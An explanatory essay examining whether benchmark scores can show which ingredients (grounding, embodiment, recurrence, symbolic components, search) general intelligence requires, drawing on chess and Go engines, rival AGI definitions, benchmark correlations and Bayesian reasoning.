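# What benchmark results can and cannot show about the necessary ingredients of general intelligence

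## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the claims drawn from them

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by benchmark score. Companies quote these scores when they release products. Anthropic, for example, introduced its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, calls benchmark performance the "preferred currency" of AI.

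Researchers and commentators also use benchmark scores to argue about what general intelligence needs. General intelligence, on a broad reading, is the ability to do or learn the full range of tasks that humans can. Some people hold that no machine will have it without a body, senses, or a part that reasons by explicit logical rules. An ingredient here means any such feature of a system or its training. Often a score doesn't show whether an ingredient matters, even though a low score from systems that lack it looks like evidence that it does, and a high score like evidence that it doesn't. Understanding why takes some knowledge of how the systems and the tests work.

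### How developers build a system

Most current AI systems use a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The architecture is the network's fixed design, which covers the number of layers, how the units connect and what operations they perform. Most leading systems use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the current step.

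The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training is called the training compute. In post-training, developers refine the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer.

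Training produces a model, which people cannot use on its own. Developers wrap it in software that sets its memory, tools and prompts. The safety report calls much of this "scaffolding", and another common term is "harness". The same model can search the web in one harness but has only its weights to rely on in another.

Systems can also adapt to a new task while solving it, which is called test-time adaptation, by reasoning for longer, searching through candidate answers or updating their weights. According to the safety report, recent progress has come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Showing that an ingredient is missing from a system's architecture is not enough to show that the system lacks it, because the ingredient can still come from the training data, the harness or the work done at test time.

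### What a score records

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports results from twelve benchmarks on which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled robots. In one of them, SIMPLE, a humanoid robot has to move around and handle objects. On four SIMPLE tasks, the model succeeded in 70.8% of attempts. The researchers then gave it recordings of successful demonstrations, from which it wrote a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. With that package available during the test, it succeeded in 90.8% of attempts.

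The weights were identical in both runs. Both numbers are valid scores for GPT-6 Astra on SIMPLE, but a leaderboard entry that gave either one without its conditions would mislead readers. The step limit also matters. On RoboDojo, another of the twelve benchmarks, success roughly tripled when the team allowed ten times the official number of steps, because the model had time to notice and fix its mistakes.

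Scoring rules can move a result just as far. The deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from across human knowledge, while refusing to answer 9% of them. On one composite leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an older Claude model answered the refused questions in Fable 5's place, and the combination came first. Where testers counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's standing dropped significantly.

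Leaderboards also differ in how they rank models. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares scores on ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, with scores on LMArena, which reflect human preferences between models' answers. A model that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other.

Benchmarks still have uses. NIST, the US standards agency, treats them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) as a common measuring instrument that cannot serve every purpose. But their errors tend to overstate a system's ability. Mitchell lists several causes, the best known of which is contamination, where a model's training data include test items or close copies of them. Test material can also leak through web access. According to a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's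 Last Exam with web search switched on, the company blocked sources known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers.

### Four disputed ingredients

Grounding is a connection, through perception or action, between words or symbols and what they refer to. A child who has touched a hot stove has a grounded grasp of "hot". Much of the dispute is about whether a system that has only read the word can have one too.

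Embodiment is having a body that senses and acts in a physical environment. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) distinguish it from grounding. They imagine a software agent that earns money online, with tools, stored files and a cooperative human to talk to. On their account, the agent is grounded by its dealings with the world outside its own symbols, though it has no body. Other researchers would also count a simulated body in a simulated world as embodiment, so two people can disagree about whether a system is embodied before they look at its benchmark scores.

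Recurrence means feeding a network's internal state back into itself from one step to the next. A recurrent network can carry a running memory through a long text, or go over the same problem repeatedly and refine its answer. Many earlier language networks were recurrent, but the standard transformer is not.

A symbolic component manipulates explicit symbols by rules. Examples are a logic engine, a program, a proof checker or even a pocket calculator. A language model may have no such component inside its network and still write a program that its harness runs.

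### Two arguments from scores

The arguments under examination are short enough to state in a line each.

- The argument from failure: systems without X fail this test, so X is necessary.
- The argument from success: a system without X passes this test, so X is unnecessary.

Here, an ingredient is necessary for a capability if nothing can have the capability without it, within stated limits on resources such as time and compute. An ingredient, or a listed set of them, is sufficient if anything that has it has the capability. An ingredient can easily be one without the other. For example, Ma and Narayanan hold that embodiment is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary for it. They presumably mean that a body can supply the right kind of contact with the world, since literal sufficiency would make a robot vacuum cleaner intelligent.

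Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, argues from the failures of current models in her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025). She reports that the best models trained on both images and text rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that they cannot find their way through mazes or predict basic physics. She concludes that building AI with spatial intelligence requires world models, which generate consistent three-dimensional worlds and predict how those worlds change when someone acts in them. She also appeals to the role of perception and action in the evolution of animal intelligence. Her company, World Labs, builds world models.

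Li's evidence was soon out of date. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra was matching or beating the best published results on most of the joint team's twelve robot benchmarks, a set that includes navigation. This doesn't refute Li, because the tasks are different and GPT-6 Astra may contain something that functions as a world model. But it does show how quickly an argument from failure can become outdated when it relies on the failures of one year's systems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, makes the same kind of argument for grounding, attributing language models' systematic errors about the physical world to their lack of physical grounding.

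Ma and Narayanan give a clear example of the argument from success. Language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a human. Ma and Narayanan call this a "proof by existence" that a system can predict language masterfully without grounding. But prediction is only one of the four properties that make up intelligence by their definition, and they think the other three (motivation, a grasp of cause and effect, and learning from experience) do need grounding.

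Even the narrow version of the claim holds only if the models that passed lacked grounding. Developers usually refine conversational models with human ratings, and Ma and Narayanan themselves cite training on human feedback as an example of how a system gets its values from outside. A defender of grounding could fairly reply that the models that passed had some grounding.

Both arguments also need a linking premise that ties the benchmark to general intelligence. Without one, a maze score shows only how well a system solves mazes. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) denies that current benchmarks have any such link to the structural requirements of general intelligence, because they do not test all 23 candidate constraints on Bakshi's own list. Bakshi also concedes that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, which makes it hard for anyone in this debate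 to tell what any general intelligence must have from what humans merely happen to have.

One response is to write down the supposed requirements first and build the tests around them. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve, with a test for each. Failing any test is supposed to rule a system out, but passing all of them proves nothing by itself, since an engineer who has read the tests can build a system to pass them. The scores also cannot show that the requirements are correct. For example, one requirement is that a system must start learning with no knowledge of its environment, and failing that test counts against a system only for someone who already accepts the requirement.

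### Rival definitions of general intelligence

The linking premise depends on what general intelligence is, and people in the field do not agree about that. Three definitions come up most.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and practice. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts his reasoning that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason. On this view, a high score means little unless we know how much experience the system needed to reach it.

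*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten areas, each worth 10% of the score, and adapts tests made for people to measure them. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

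OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018. Simon Willison, a software developer who has traced its history, points out that it once mattered contractually, because OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft and someone would have to determine when AGI had arrived.

The choice of definition can settle a dispute about necessary ingredients, such as embodiment, before anyone runs a test. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so a body would matter only if some mental ability depended on it. OpenAI's definition covers "most economically valuable work", and that work includes cooking and nursing. Whether a system needs a body then depends on how much of the economy is physical and on what "most" means, which are questions for economists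 as much as for AI researchers.

Whether a single system counts as generally intelligent can also depend on the definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a system can outperform an educated adult on tasks that reward knowledge and still score near the minimum on the unfamiliar puzzles used as a proxy for Chollet's definition. The paper also raises the concern that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may end up measuring only skill at that kind of puzzle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all three definitions. It argues that Chollet's and that of Hendrycks and colleagues are both modeled on human cognition, which is not truly general, and that OpenAI's covers only economically valuable tasks.

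### The checks, in order

Someone who meets either argument can put it through the following checks.

1. State the claim precisely: which ingredient, which capability, whose definition of general intelligence, and within what limits on resources.
2. Work out what the result would imply if it were sound. One success can refute a claim of necessity, and no number of failures can establish one.
3. Find out what the score measures, including whether contamination or a shortcut could have produced it.
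4. Compare the systems at equal compute. A useful figure is the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more compute the older method would need to match the newer one.
5. Isolate the component with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part, keeps the rest fixed and measures the change.
6. Find where the ingredient sits. It may be in the harness when everyone is looking at the network.
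7. Ask whether the training data supplied the ingredient that the system supposedly did without.
8. Check that the tests cover what the ingredient is for. A written exam is a poor place to discover the use of hands.
9. See whether a mathematical proof can settle what scores cannot, and what the proof has to assume.

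## Stating the claim precisely

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. It describes Go as one of the domains that "require precise and sophisticated lookahead in vast search spaces". In lookahead search, a program considers a move, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, and then plays whichever move leads to the best position it found.

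Most Go players would agree that playing Go well requires look-ahead, but the claim is too vague to test. "Require" has at least three meanings, and it isn't clear how good the play has to be. A program can also benefit from look-ahead that somebody else did earlier, without doing any during the game. To test such a claim, we have to specify how strong the necessity is, what the ingredient is necessary for, and where in the system it is supposed to be.

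### How strong is "necessary"?

The strongest version of the claim is that no possible system could have the capability without the ingredient. This is false for search during play, and we can show that without an experiment. Chess and Go have no hidden information or chance, so every position has a best move, and a program could play perfectly by looking up its moves in a table that listed a best move for every position. But filling in that table by checking every possible sequence of moves would be infeasible. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put the number of sequences at roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. Their figures give about 10^123 sequences for chess (b ≈ 35, d ≈ 80) and about 10^360 for Go (b ≈ 250, d ≈ 150), compared with around 10^80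 atoms in the observable universe.

A more useful claim is that, with the resources people have now, no system can have the capability without the ingredient. The giant table is then irrelevant, because nobody has the resources to build it. This version must specify the resources and the date, and it can stop being true, because an ingredient that every system needed with the resources of 1997 may be optional today.

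Some people who call an ingredient necessary mean only that the first system with the capability will contain it. That is a forecast about what engineers will build, which depends on what they know, what hardware they can buy and which ideas they happen to try first. It can come true even if a system could have the capability without the ingredient.

It is easy to argue for one of these meanings and conclude another. Bakshi asks what general intelligence would require "in any substrate" and defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given sufficient time and information. That is the boldest meaning, and it sets no limit on resources. But the evidence comes from existing AI systems, human evolution, law and economics, which all concern agents with tightly limited resources. With unlimited time and storage, a system could replace much of its cleverness with a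 very large lookup table. Chollet could reasonably answer that a table has no intelligence because it never acquires a skill, but that answer rests on his definition, not on any test result.

### Necessary for what?

An ingredient might be necessary for a benchmark score, for a capability or for general intelligence. A score can rise while a related capability declines. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) gave one copy of a strong chess network further training on puzzles alone. That copy improved more on tactical puzzles than any other version in the study, but it lost about 260 Elo points of playing strength (a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four). Its puzzle scores would therefore have been a misleading guide to what good chess requires.

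An argument from a capability to general intelligence needs the linking premise, and sometimes its conclusion shifts unnoticed from general intelligence to something else. Part of Bakshi's case for grounding is that an agent whose words have no connection to the world it shares with other people can neither testify in court nor enter into a contract. That may be true, but it makes grounding a condition of legal standing, not of general intelligence. Ten-year-olds usually can't sign binding contracts either, and nobody doubts that they are generally intelligent.

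### Where is the ingredient supposed to sit?

There are four places where a system can have an ingredient.

- Built into the architecture. Recurrence is the plainest case, since a designer can point to the loop in the network's diagram.
- Carried in the training data. Text by people who can see and touch may bring some sensory knowledge with it, for example.
- Supplied as a tool at run time, the way a harness can give a language model a calculator or a proof checker.
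- Learned inside the network. Training can adjust the weights until they carry out a function that nobody designed in.

The last of these is the hardest to rule out, because it does not appear in a diagram or a list of tools. Checking for it requires examining the network's internal activity.

### Packages with replaceable parts

Most AI ingredients are of a kind that the philosopher John Mackie described in the 1960s and 1970s in his work on causation. In his example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit isn't enough by itself, but it is enough together with oxygen, the absence of a sprinkler system and some other conditions. An arsonist with petrol or a burning tree falling on the roof could also burn the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS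 condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. That is, it is a needed part of one combination that works, though other combinations would work too.

With two of the packages written out and the smaller conditions left aside, the logic is:

fire ↔ (short circuit ∧ oxygen ∧ no sprinklers) ∨ (arsonist ∧ petrol ∧ oxygen)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ↔ means that one side holds exactly when the other does. Without the short circuit the first package fails, but the second can still cause the fire. Oxygen is in both packages, so no fire starts without it. An ingredient is necessary only if it belongs to every package that produces the result, including those nobody has put together yet.

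Mackie also held that people judge causes against a "causal field", the background they treat as fixed. An insurance investigator, for example, doesn't list oxygen among the causes of a fire. In AI, this background usually includes the available chips and money, and when those change, new packages of ingredients become possible. A claim that an ingredient is necessary therefore has to state the resource limits it assumes.

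Most AI ingredients resemble the short circuit because developers care about the result and usually have substitutes. More data, longer training or a tool can make up for something missing from the network's design. For example, AlphaGo benefited from training on records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did without them.

### Search at run time: Deep Blue and AlphaGo

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 special-purpose chips that examined 126 million positions a second on average in its longer searches. In three minutes it could check every line about twelve moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing sequences further. Search was an ingredient its designers built in, partly in the chips' circuits.

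Yet the 1996 version of Deep Blue also searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, and Kasparov beat it 4–2. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they judged the machine's search already acceptable and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. It grew from around 6,400 features to over 8,000. Search contributed to the rematch win but was plainly not the only factor.

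Computers took longer to master Go, partly because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. Its developers first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict an expert's move 57% of the time, then improved a copy by having it play against itself. They trained another network to predict the winner from any position. During a game, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. It used the move-predicting network to choose which ones to follow, and the winner-predicting network, together with quick simulated games, to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

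The human records helped. A copy of the human-imitating network that had improved through self-play won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. A careful observer in 2016 could have concluded that superhuman Go needed human examples.

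AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned Go without human game records, starting from random play and training only on games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its developers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting the moves of human professionals, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day. Human records were useful in one method for reaching this level of play, but not necessary for it.

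AlphaGo Zero kept search and also used it to train the network. For each position in its practice games, it ran 1,600 simulations, which usually found a stronger move than the network's first choice. The network then learned to predict what the search had chosen, and the improved network made the next round of searching stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and their co-authors describe this as putting look-ahead "inside the training loop".

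"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" also reports results for a larger version, trained for 40 days. It rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network just played the move it gave the highest probability. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, used search on 176 graphics processors and rated 3,144 on the same scale, only 89 points above the larger version without search. So whether Go "requires" look-ahead at run time depends on whether the standard is beating a European champion or matching the strongest program in the world.

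### Search in the data: chess since 2024

Chess researchers then tried to remove search from play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's score for a given move. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest score, without working through any replies.

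Ruoss and colleagues' chess network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have done this from memory, because only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in the training data. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which the team calls grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The team offers three explanations for the difference. People resign lost games while programs play on. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional blunders more severely.

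Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. Online ratings run well above those from in-person games, and nobody had tested any of these networks in long games, where grandmasters earn the title. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the word on the basis of puzzle results and a 5–0 record against one player rated a little over 2100. "Master strength" is a safer description.

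The network played without look-ahead, but each of the 15.3 billion scores it was trained on came from a small search by Stockfish. It imitated Stockfish well but imperfectly, rating 2299 in the team's own tournament against 2711 for Stockfish on the setting that had produced the scores. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than it.

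"Without search at run time" is also slightly too strong. When the network had an overwhelming advantage, it tended to switch between different ways of winning and sometimes failed to win. So when it scored its top five moves all above 99%, the team used a Stockfish search to confirm the evaluation and choose among them. This only affected games that were already won, so it can't explain how the network reached those winning positions.

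Later networks are stronger and still learn from search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a transformer with 191 million parameters for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. On a scale that kept the 2024 network at 2299, the transformer rated 2374 when it played its first choice and 2466 when it compared the positions that each legal move led to. Playing its first choice took about one fifty-sixth as much computation as the 2024 network needed. It trained on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions before each move. In early tests, the kind of network that guided this search made almost no difference to the final strength, and Monroe and colleagues conclude that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025)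 describes another searchless player, with Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

Miłosz and colleagues went a step further and removed search from part of the training. They started from Leela's released Chessformer network and trained it further through self-play without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. This required a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. Without any such restraint, self-play collapsed onto a single line of moves. The extra training also never recovered a puzzle solution that the original network had given less than about a 5% chance. The network still relied on what it had learned from search in its earlier training.

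Some of the look-ahead may now be inside the networks. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the internal activity of a Leela transformer and found evidence that it represents good future moves, although it produces its answer in a single pass. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies the same network, reports that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues report that in tactical puzzles the middle layers often find the winning move, and the final layer replaces it with a safer one. So a network that fails a puzzle may still have looked ahead.

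### The claim after the three decisions

The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on one widely used list. These ratings come from a different pool of players, so they can't be compared with the 2466 above. Using the new Chessformer network in Leela's search raised the engine's rating by over 100 points. "Chess needs look-ahead" is therefore several claims, which have different answers.

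| Claim | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No possible system can play perfect chess without search at run time. | False, because a complete table of best moves would do it. |
| No affordable system can reach master strength without search at run time. | False since 2024, if Stockfish's help in won positions doesn't count. |
| No affordable system can match the best engines without search at run time. | Nobody has refuted it. |
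| No affordable system can reach master strength unless search also shaped its training. | Open, on the evidence of these systems. |
| General intelligence requires look-ahead. | Chess ratings can't settle it without a linking premise. |

The fourth claim is the interesting one, and it is harder to test than it looks. Leaving engines out of the training is not enough, because people look ahead too, and records of their games contain the results of doing so. For example, the self-improved network from the 2016 AlphaGo work learned from human moves and then from games against itself, with no search in either stage. Playing without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard that ran 100,000 simulations per move. But the human moves it learned from were chosen by people who had looked ahead. A clean test would need a network that starts from random play,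 never sees a human or engine game, and does no search in training or in play.

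## What a success or a failure implies

Suppose someone trained the chess network just described. If it reached master strength, that would refute the claim that master-level chess needs search. If it played badly, the claim might be true, but the network might also have been too small or not trained for long enough.

Any test of whether an ingredient X is necessary is lopsided in this way. A system either has X or lacks it, and either passes the test or fails it, which makes four cases.

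| | The system passes | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks X | X is not necessary for that score, given the resources the system used. | Nothing follows about X from this result alone. |
| It has X | Everything in the system, taken together, is enough for that score. X may have contributed nothing. | X is not enough by itself. It may still be necessary. |

A benchmark result can settle whether an ingredient X is necessary only if a system passes without X. One such system is enough to show that X is unnecessary, because a claim of necessity covers every system. But the score must be valid, and X must actually be absent, including from the harness and the training data.

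When a system without a proposed ingredient fails, the failure is weak evidence that the ingredient is necessary, because the system also lacks countless other things. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence in which someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. GPT-2 made the total five. It had no body and no symbolic component, and it was also small. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* (2022) reports that an advanced version of GPT-3, which also had no body but was much larger, made the total three when given the same sentence.

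The history of chess and Go includes examples of the other two cases. AlphaGo used human game records to beat Fan Hui, but AlphaGo Zero later trained without them. The 1996 version of Deep Blue used search and lost to Kasparov, but its loss was not evidence that a chess program can do without search.

### Affirming the consequent

The usual mistake in interpreting benchmark success is affirming the consequent, which means reasoning from "if P, then Q" and "Q" to "P". In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) finds this mistake in claims that benchmark scores reveal general intelligence. A generally intelligent system would give the right answers, and this system gave the right answers, so people conclude that it is generally intelligent. Roitblat compares this to working out who took the cookies from the fact that the jar is empty.

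One of Roitblat's examples is WinoGrande, a test in which the solver has to work out which noun an ambiguous word refers to. Its makers meant it to require common sense. Roitblat counts ten models that score above 85%, but the scores don't show what method any of them used. In one sentence of this type, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A model could get that right merely because "feared" tends to appear near "councilmen" in its training text. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a 2023 paper, makes the same point with clocks. Two clocks can keep the same time by different mechanisms, so knowing that one is digital doesn't show that the other is.

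The argument from failure has the same flaw. If X is necessary, systems without X will fail, but their failure doesn't prove that X is necessary. The argument from success is valid, because a system without X could not pass if X were necessary. But a pass shows only that X is not necessary for that test.

Correct answers on a benchmark can be evidence of general intelligence without proving it, so Roitblat goes too far in calling benchmarks "of no value" for that inference. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a system without general intelligence would be to get the same result.

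### What each side has to add

To get from a test to general intelligence, both sides need a linking premise, but they need different ones.

- Someone who concludes that general intelligence needs X has to add that any generally intelligent system would pass the test. The argument is then: general intelligence → pass, and pass → X, so general intelligence → X.
- Someone who concludes that general intelligence does not need X has to add that passing the test is enough for general intelligence. The argument is then: this system passed without X, and pass → general intelligence, so here is general intelligence without X.

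Each premise is the converse of the other, and often only one is plausible for a given test. Nearly any generally intelligent system would pass a test of adding small numbers, but a pocket calculator would too, so passing is far from sufficient for general intelligence. Almost all generally intelligent people would fail to beat Lee Sedol at Go, so even a proof that Go at that level requires search would not show that general intelligence requires it. Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem, since probably nobody could answer most of its questions.

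Easy tests are therefore better for arguing that an ingredient is necessary, and hard, broad tests for arguing that it isn't. A test that all generally intelligent systems pass and all other systems fail would work for both arguments, but it would amount to a definition of general intelligence, which the two sides disagree about.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus does not accept an image generator's success on a few prompts as mastery of the underlying ability, yet he treats its failures on other prompts as a sign that AGI is still some way off. People often accuse critics like him of moving the goalposts, but the two judgments are consistent. He can hold that any generally intelligent system would pass a test and also that passing it isn't enough to show general intelligence. However, to blame the failures on one missing ingredient, he would also have to show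 that no system can pass without it, which the failures alone cannot establish.

### How well one score predicts another

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the best evidence that a pass is a sign of something general. The research group Epoch AI measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

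Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses data from the group's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks, to find the dimensions that best account for the differences between models. A single dimension, on which all the benchmarks count positively, captures about half of the variation. One other dimension is borderline statistically significant, and the rest look like noise.

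A language model that does well on one benchmark will therefore probably do well on the next. This is useful to know, but passing a benchmark is still far from sufficient for general intelligence. Epoch AI warns that the correlations between benchmarks rest on few observations, in some cases only five shared models. The range of release dates also inflates the correlations. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

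The correlations also depend on which systems take the tests. José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019) compares AI with human intelligence testing, where people who do well on some tests usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this more than a century ago. In one analysis, he split the people he had tested into two groups. The average correlation between the same tests was 0.78 in the group of low ability and 0.47 in the group of normal ability. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this difference is real and what causes it, but it illustrates Hernández-Orallo's point that the correlation depends on both the tests and the test-takers.

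Disputes about ingredients usually concern systems built in unusual ways. Epoch AI's correlations come from models that are mostly alike, so they may not hold for such systems. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Using a correlation measured on chatbots to estimate its general ability from its Go results would have given a badly wrong answer.

Even among chatbots, it isn't clear why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

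The psychologist Steven Pinker described something like the contingent world in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published. Pinker's example was a magazine's overall ratings for cars. A car with a more powerful engine often has a better suspension and sound system too, presumably because the manufacturer spent more on all three, but nobody learns how engines work from that correlation.

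Epoch AI's other dimension provides slight evidence for the contingent world. Models at one end are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and models at the other end have the opposite profile. The five models at the first end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic concentrated on computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. This also weakens the premise that any generally intelligent system would pass a given test, because a model can be among the best overall and still do badly on something its developer neglected.

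A better check would be to see whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill correlate with the general dimension. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they don't know which skills are unusual.

### Updating on failures and passes

If a score is evidence and not proof, we can ask how much it should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.30 that X is necessary for passing some test. If X is necessary, every system without it fails. If it isn't, a system without it still fails 80% of the time for other reasons, such as too little training. Then one system without X fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X is necessary becomes

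0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.86 ≈ 0.35

The failure barely moves the observer, because it was likely either way. Ten failures do much more if they are independent. The chance that all ten would happen for other reasons is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, and the probability that X is necessary rises to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.107) ≈ 0.80

The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 0.8. If the test were so hard that 99% of attempts failed for other reasons, ten independent failures would only raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.32. If half of attempts failed for other reasons, the same ten failures would raise it above 0.99. Repeated failures are therefore strong evidence only when the attempts had a fair chance of succeeding.

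The attempts also have to be independent. Ten near-identical systems that all fail count as little more than one attempt, because whatever stopped one probably stopped the rest. If the ten systems amount to two independent attempts, the observer's probability should be 0.40, not 0.80.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which could also process images, did so in 97% of such cases. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and between more accurate models.

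Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper's suggested causes include overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and the common transformer design. Some of the agreement may also come from answers that had leaked into the training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its preliminary analysis suggests that an alternative to the transformer, such as Mamba, may not add enough diversity.

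Now suppose that a system apparently without X passes. If X is necessary, this ought to be impossible, but the answers may have leaked or X may have been present without anyone noticing. Say that such a spurious pass has a 5% chance when X is necessary, and that a pass has a 20% chance when it isn't. The probability that X is necessary falls to

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.015 / 0.155 ≈ 0.10

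When a system without X passes, the observer's confidence that X is necessary falls, but not to zero, and how far it falls depends on how much the observer trusts the test. With a 15% chance of a spurious pass, it would fall only to 0.24. Allowing for spurious passes also makes failures slightly less informative, because a system without X could then pass even if X is necessary. With a 5% chance of a spurious pass, ten independent failures bring the observer's confidence to 0.70 instead of 0.80, and a single pass cancels out about eight failures.

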